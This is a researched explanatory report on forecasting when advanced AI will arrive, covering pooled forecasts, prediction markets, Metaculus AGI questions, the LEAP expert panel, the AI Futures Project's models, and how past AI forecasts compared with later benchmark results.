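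The argument for extremising, which means pushing the pooled figure away from 50%, is that each person may hold only part of the evidence. Suppose three people start at 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that takes them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds, getting 343 to 27, or about 93%. The mean of the three forecasts is 70%, which is too cautious. If all three had read the same article, however, 70% would be right.

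A common formula for extremising raises the odds to some power. The table uses a power of 2, which turns odds of 60 to 40 into 3,600 to 1,600, or 69%. Organisers can choose the power by testing it on past questions. For AI timelines, they have few suitable past questions, and there is less reason to extremise because forecasters share so much evidence.

### Why markets struggle with distant questions

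A prediction market pools opinions through trade. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 40%. People with strong evidence can bet more, and people who are often wrong run out of money, so some people's opinions affect the price more than others'. Markets did fairly well in the Good Judgment Project's tournament, where most questions resolved within a year.

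If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, even two who disagree completely about whether AI will reach some milestone by 2050 won't bet against each other on it. A dollar that arrives in 24 years is worth about 39 cents today, so a trader who is certain that the milestone will arrive would pay at most 39 cents for a "yes" contract, and one who is certain that it won't would pay at most 39 cents for a "no". Together they offer 78 cents, but the exchange needs a full dollar from them to cover the eventual payout. At 4%, the same is true of any contract that runs for more than about 18 years.

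An exchange can fix this by paying interest on the stakes. Traders can also plan to sell early, but then they are partly betting on what other traders will think in a few years.

Even with interest, traders gain little by correcting the price of a contract that resolves many years from now. If a contract costs 30 cents and the true probability is 40%, the buyer expects to gain a third of the purchase price. That is an excellent return over a month, but over 24 years it is about 1.2% a year, which hardly justifies researching the question.

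A further problem with bets on advanced AI is that the value of the winnings depends on which side wins. If the milestone leads to enormous wealth or to catastrophe, an extra dollar will mean little to people who bet on "yes", while people who bet on "no" would collect in a more ordinary world where a dollar still matters. Traders who expect this will pay less for "yes" than their beliefs suggest, so the price will understate the probability.

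### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus users stake their reputations instead of money, so no one's savings are locked up. The platform has two long-running questions on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), one about "weakly general AI" and the other about "general AI". An early wording of the weakly general question, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can do all of the following:

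- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots that judges mistake for people
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the reader has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
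- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system also has to be "unified", so developers can't just combine a chatbot with a game player. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance. Either a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough to resolve the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. Metaculus describes every task as easy for a typical college-educated person.

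The general AI question sets a higher bar. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a market that uses play money, specifies a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio. In an adversarial test, the judges actively try to expose the machine. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the system also needs expertise in many fields, success on hard intelligence tests, and robotic skills such as assembling a car from a demonstration or written instructions. (The question accepts a scale model.)

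The weakly general question opened in January 2020. The Decoder reported that the median forecast had since moved from around 2050 to 2026. The table shows more recent medians. The 2025 figures come from Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and from earlier and later copies of the same page. The February 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and the July 2026 figures come from Metaculus's list of AGI questions.

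| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Between February 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved ten months later, although AI systems improved a great deal. In August 2025, the community gave a one-in-four chance that a system would qualify by 9 January 2026, and none did. The criteria may explain part of the delay. A system must pass all four of a set of rather old tests, and AI companies have little reason to spend time on one of them, Montezuma's Revenge. A later median could mean that forecasters expect slower progress or only that they doubt anyone will run the tests.

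In October 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, roughly three to four years earlier than the medians for general AI around that time. Forecasters may well be allowing those years for robotics and the other extra requirements for general AI. But only 175 people had answered the Turing test question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI by July 2026, so the gap could also be due to differences in who answered.

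Distant markets can be thinly traded. Manifold's copy closes in 2100, and apparently only 23 people had traded in it. Its expected date of 2036 looks later than Metaculus's, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because Manifold's figure is a mean, which a few very late dates can raise, and Metaculus's is a median.

All the readings in the table also predate METR's November report.

### The LEAP panel

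Metaculus users choose which questions to answer and when to update, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute picks its forecasters and surveys them regularly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Each round, or wave, covers a theme such as robotics or the economy, and panelists give probabilities or dates with written explanations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations.

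"Expert" has a broader meaning in LEAP than in AI Impacts' survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. It also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. More than half of the experts came from economics or policy. This mix suits questions about how AI will affect society, but it means that a LEAP median is not the view of AI researchers.

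The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in the results is less likely to come from a change in who answered. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, with their answers in the first wave nine months earlier. They forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

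The eighth wave also asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. And running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same report describes the milestone differently, as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

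The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the superforecasters' median was similar. Panelists also forecast when this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. To include it, multiply each probability by 0.8:

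| By the end of | Experts' chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts therefore give AGI by 2050 an overall chance of about 40%. That reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens in about 2057 if the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. A headline saying that AI experts expect AGI by 2050 overstates their confidence.

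The calculation is only illustrative, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. For example, one of three panelists might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The second might give 80% and 20%, and the third 95% and 90%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 16% and about 86%, so the median is 30%. The institute could get the right figure by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

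AGI could also exist before a majority of panelists agree that it does. They might argue for years about whether a system outperforms professionals in every occupation, which would push the date later. Future panelists have to serve as judges because no test covers every job, but this means forecasters must predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

An earlier LEAP question had a worse problem of this kind. It asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, and the institute at first treated the answers as probabilities. The essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised this because someone who thinks a scenario is 51% likely, and expects everyone to recognise it if it happens, might reasonably predict that 100% of panelists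 will choose it. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report in response. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for a probability directly.

Across all the questions in the first waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. They also note that the vast majority of forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel may have been too cautious in the short term, since AI beat most panelists' near-term expectations on benchmarks, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026).

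A median date also doesn't show how much the panelists think a milestone matters. In the fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, and the institute's summary called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many respondents who gave early dates also wrote that such a win would mean little in practice. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its article draws on the institute's full report.

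### Forecasters who build models

Unlike most LEAP panelists and Metaculus users, the AI Futures Project publishes the calculation behind its dates. This small research group wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development, and it maintains a mathematical model of AI progress. One of the model's main milestones is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

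AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount, to mid-2030, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a simple version of the calculation. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months,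 giving a date of spring 2028.

Publishing the inputs lets other people see what the date depends on. With a doubling time of eight months, the same calculation gives mid-2029. With a doubling time of five months but a current uplift of only 1.2, it gives the first half of 2029. The evidence on both inputs is weak. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because developers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the lower figure is a median for a group of heavy users and the higher one is a different kind of average, so they aren't directly comparable. Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate than the surveys imply, partly out of respect for colleagues' opinions.

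The group also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue and METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which may therefore share errors. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although its members mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

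The forecasters adjust the model's output. Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland made his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the previous model and is glad he did.

METR's November report then changed the group's views far more than any earlier evidence had. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from it that AI was already progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November 2026. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers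 without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Simple extrapolations in the update put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among the runs of the authors' full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. The authors wrote the update quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would overturn the main conclusions. They haven't worked out why their model had been so wrong.

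Most of the change comes from METR's statement that it wouldn't be surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The case for 2027 is much weaker at the low end of that range. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the forecast should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also wonders why people needed METR's report to believe what AI companies had already been saying about their own pace. Lifland's median was about 2030 before the report. If one partly redacted report can move a careful forecaster by three years, the 2030 date was never very secure, and the new one probably isn't either.

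*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the dates that other individual forecasters have published for AGI. Almost all the revisions it records in 2025 moved the date later, while every revision between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

### Disagreement over definitions and disagreement about the world

The headline dates now range from 2027 to 2050, and the date for full automation of labour in AI Impacts' survey is even later. The table shows that these dates are answers to different questions.

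| Forecasters | Milestone | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI (four tests) | 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | 2032 | None |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
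| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 2047 | Happens before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 | Happens before 2100 |

Some of the spread comes from these definitions and conditions. For example, AI could take over research at one company years before most panelists agree that it outperforms professionals in every office job. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has also forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible. Metaculus users and LEAP panelists have to allow for regulation, pauses and wars. Someone who expects governments to slow AI down could agree with the AI Futures Project about the technology and still forecast a later date on Metaculus.

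A single forecaster can seem inconsistent when people confuse the mode of a forecast with its median. *AI 2027* was built around a mode, the single most likely year. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* notes that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent compared that mode with a later median, which exaggerated how far the group's views had moved. The mode usually comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, so someone can think 2027 is the most likely year and still put the median at 2030 or later.

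But definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. The LEAP panel's question about METR's coding benchmark has the same precise criteria for everyone. Panelists forecast when AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. That nine-year gap reflects different views of how fast AI will improve. On AGI, the two groups of LEAP specialists differ by only three years, but under one definition the middle half of the experts' pooled forecast covers 26 years, from 2039 to 2065.

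Much of the factual disagreement is about whether progress on well-specified tests carries over to ordinary work. The AI Futures Project relies on METR's estimate, which draws on such tests. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict extrapolations from such tests. He reports that the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

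Naam's data come mostly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures, while METR's report is about Anthropic. So the two sides may be describing different companies as well as different kinds of work. Comparable data on real tasks from all three companies would do more to resolve the disagreement than pooling forecasts again.

Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. A superhuman AI researcher could lead to much broader abilities within months if each improvement makes the next one come faster. But if the need for experiments, computing power or human judgment slows progress, the LEAP panel's version of AGI could still be decades away even if that researcher arrives in 2027.

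Experts have at least broadly agreed on the direction of change. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compared five kinds of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. Because the groups use different milestones, a change in definitions is unlikely to explain the shift. But they were all watching the same AI systems improve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be. The review judged none of the forecasts especially reliable.

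## Checking past AI forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will match people in 2050, but many forecasters have also made shorter-term forecasts, mostly about benchmark scores, and some of these can now be checked. AI progress exceeded most of the forecasts that skilled forecasters made in 2021 and 2022. Later forecasts have overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others. People disagree about whether the early misses reveal a fault in how good forecasters think about AI.

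### How to grade an old forecast

Grading a forecast starts with its exact wording and the date it was made. In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest to forecast the best score any AI would have reached by 30 June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the forecasters predicted 12.7% and that the best score was 50.3%. The forecasters underestimated progress, but they did expect the score to nearly double within a year, from 6.9%, and to pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast at the time.

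The grader then has to determine the outcome. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a model Google published on the day the question resolved. If it had come out a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. The rules about what counts can matter as much. Readers of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) argued about whether to accept a later MATH score of 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code, because the human contests behind the benchmark ban calculators.

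A yes-or-no forecast can then get a Brier score. For a forecast that spreads probability over many possible scores, one simple check is where the outcome falls in the distribution. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one outcome in ten will be above their 90th percentile and one in ten below their 10th. The MATH result fell far into the upper tail.

The last step is to work out how much evidence the questions provide together, since one strong new model can settle many of them at once. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r with one another, their average is about as informative as

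n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions about AI are worth about two.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to examine old AI timelines together. It uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He replaced a range with its midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year by which human-level AI was 50% likely, he used that year. If someone had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date without adjusting it.

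This made the predictions comparable but discarded their uncertainty. Someone who said "between 2020 and 2060" gets the same entry as someone who was sure of 2040. No one can calculate a Brier score from such data, so the study mostly describes patterns in the predictions rather than their accuracy.

The predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away, because 34 of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years away. They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

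Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time horizons were similar to those of the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions suffered from the same biases. This is weak evidence, because only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed by 2012, which excludes any recent prediction of a distant date.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this finding rests on a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The public spreadsheet had a column for how each person reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry, but no column for whether the person was an expert. They apparently treated the people with that entry as the experts. An AI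 researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, and five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups.

Armstrong later grouped the predictions by the predictor's actual field and compared them. The table combines his figures with medians that AI Impacts calculated from an edited version of the same data. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on human-level AI.

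| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups clearly differ, although each contains few predictions. The differences don't show who is right. AGI researchers may know more than outsiders, or people may choose the field because they were already optimistic about it.

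Published predictions may also be a poor guide to what researchers thought in general. The famous failures, such as Simon's prediction that machines could do any human work by 1985, came from people willing to put a date in print. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* cites an early survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie in which the median researcher expected to wait fifty years, longer than the twenty to forty years common in later surveys. But Michie apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the true median may have been lower.

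### Four benchmarks and a jump in mathematics

Benchmark forecasts are easier to grade because the results arrive soon and are numerical. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted results on four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% by June 2022 and the result was about 68%, again far into the tail of their distribution. AI also did somewhat better than they expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat worse on the robustness benchmark, which involved classifying images that an adversary had altered to fool it.

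Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may partly explain their misses. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% range, but he didn't think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without this limit. The 50.3% that AI reached on MATH in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

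After the jump, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The actual MATH score was 69.6%, slightly lower than he expected (the 41st percentile of his distribution), and the MMLU score was 86.4%, slightly higher than he expected (the 66th percentile). When he graded the forecasts in 2023, he ranked the Metaculus community marginally ahead of himself and Hypermind last. He graded his own forecasts, and on only two questions, but the result suggests that people who took the 2022 surprise seriously could forecast the next year fairly well.

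### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

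The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well also have distinctive views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. By 2025 it could grade 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that later occurred. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the last row refers to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

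| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how correlated the questions are. Treated as yes-or-no events, the outcomes were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the questions are independent, multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But language models from the same few companies produced all four results, and three of the four tests involve mathematics or exam questions. If the four count as one question, the odds fall to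 about 3 to 1.

Despite the superforecasters' weakness on AI, they and the experts were almost equally accurate across the 38 questions, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

However, individual participants didn't beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the method that continued the trend.

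The participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. A planner who adjusted all of the group's technology forecasts toward faster progress, to correct for its pessimism about AI, would have made the climate forecasts worse.

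The answer to the institute's main question was disappointing, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. The grading therefore does little to help someone choose between an optimist and a pessimist about 2100.

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, seems to have made a similar mistake. The institute itself reports that AI exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations on benchmarks, although the panelists had seen nearly three more years of AI progress than the XPT's participants.

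### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. A July 2021 study of 64 resolved AI questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites that study and analyses forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers.

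A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 gives a more recent mixture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results. (On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline.)

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
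| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

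The forecasters were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. The overestimate may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI later examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and The Decoder reports that at least 59% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold even from the correct one. Many forecasters had expected a trend of two- or threefold growth to continue.

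The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

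These respondents were unusually bullish, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence by 2030, yet they still underestimated revenue by almost half. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it sooner, so one year of scores evidently isn't enough to tell whose timeline is right.

The survey's questions track the worldview behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project, summarises the results much as Epoch does. On some other measures, *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast, as Naam's figures for research tasks at OpenAI suggest. Its authors changed their forecasts to later dates in 2025, before moving them earlier again.

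A forecaster who moves a date later hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In August 2025, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 9 January 2026. It didn't, so the forecast received a good Brier score of 0.06. The community then had to spread that 25% over later dates. Without any other news, the new median should be the date by which the old forecast had reached 62.5% (the original 25% plus half of the remaining 75%). Even a perfectly calibrated median will therefore move later for as long as the milestone fails to arrive, and only an unusually large shift suggests that the original forecast was too early.

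### When would AI match the best forecasters?

Predictions about AI's forecasting ability are a useful test because several people gave dates for a similar milestone, and we can now begin to check them against events. On a 2025 podcast, the statistician Nate Silver said that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it within one or two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared these predictions with results from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

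In October 2025 the best AI model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. AI was improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate it would close the gap in 15 months, or by about May 2026 counting from the leading model's release in February 2025. The researchers' own straight-line extrapolation, which also used other models, gave November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

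Metaculus (2026) has published a similar trend line for its own questions. In February 2026, it projected that AI could outperform the Metaculus community by April 2026 and its Pro Forecasters, paid forecasters chosen for their track records, by mid-2027.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver, 2025 | AI matches top forecasters | About 2035 to 2040 | Far too late if ForecastBench counts |
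| Cowen, 2025 | The same | About 2026 to 2027 | Close |
| Bastani and colleagues, October 2025 | AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench | November 2026 | Likely reached by July 2026 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AI passes the Metaculus community | April 2026 | Close, but not reached, by May 2026 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AI passes the Pro Forecasters | Mid-2027 | Not reached by May 2026 |

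The ForecastBench outcome comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, and the Metaculus comparison comes from *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*. The institute's projected date was probably several months too late. Metaculus's projected date for AI to pass its community was too early, though it isn't yet clear by how much.

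The institute's date was too late, probably because Bastani and colleagues measured models that used simple prompts and had no access to news. The leading system in July 2026 searched for current information and combined several models, and Bastani and colleagues had warned that better-equipped systems would probably do better. The forecast interval was more than two years wide, so the outcome doesn't show that the straight line was an especially good method.

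Silver has some grounds to object. He gave no probabilities or resolution criteria, and ForecastBench contains only yes-or-no questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison with newer AI systems depends on a statistical adjustment. The remaining difference is too small to tell who is better. Silver could accept all of this evidence and still say that top forecasters are ahead on harder questions. But if he meant his range to leave only a 10% chance of an earlier date, he must have thought that even rough parity within a year was very unlikely.

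### Why good forecasters underestimated AI

The blog Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations that forecasting experts give for the repeated underestimates. The first is that good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and because AI abilities improve together, one surprise about the overall speed of progress between 2022 and 2026 could produce many misses. On this view, forecasters should keep their methods and expect future errors in both directions.

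How surprising the XPT results are depends on how correlated the four questions were. Suppose the published probabilities are the chances that the superforecasters gave to AI doing at least as well as it did. They average 9.7%, so a calibrated forecaster should see AI do this well on about one question in ten. The chance of seeing it on all four would be about one in 10,000 if the questions were independent, but still about one in ten if their outcomes always moved together.

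The other explanation is that the superforecasters' usual method doesn't suit AI. They start with a historical base rate and adjust it slightly for current circumstances. This beats reasoning from a big idea in most fields, but one big idea may have been right about AI, namely that performance improves fairly predictably as companies train larger models on more data with more computing power. If so, a forecaster who relied on the slower progress of earlier decades would keep underestimating progress for as long as companies kept scaling up.

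Even if this is right, forecasters may have chosen the wrong base rate. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 article suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump that later surprised forecasters on MATH. A forecaster who started from such cases would have given a high score more probability, even without a theory of scaling.

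AI beat forecasts from 2021 and 2022, then beat others made after forecasters could learn from those results, which is some evidence that the misses weren't all due to a single surprise. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reports that her January 2026 prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too conservative by early March. But Steinhardt's 2023 forecasts and several of the 2025 benchmark forecasts were about right. People are also more likely to discuss a big miss than an accurate forecast, so any list of failures will exaggerate the problem.

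Results from independent periods would help separate the two explanations, but more misses from the same period would not, because both explanations predict them. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of beating the median forecast in any given year under the first explanation and an 80% chance under the second. Each year in which AI beats the forecast then favours the second explanation by only 1.6 to 1, so it would take five such years in a row to reach odds of about 10 to 1. A year in which AI falls short would favour the first explanation by 2.5 to 1.

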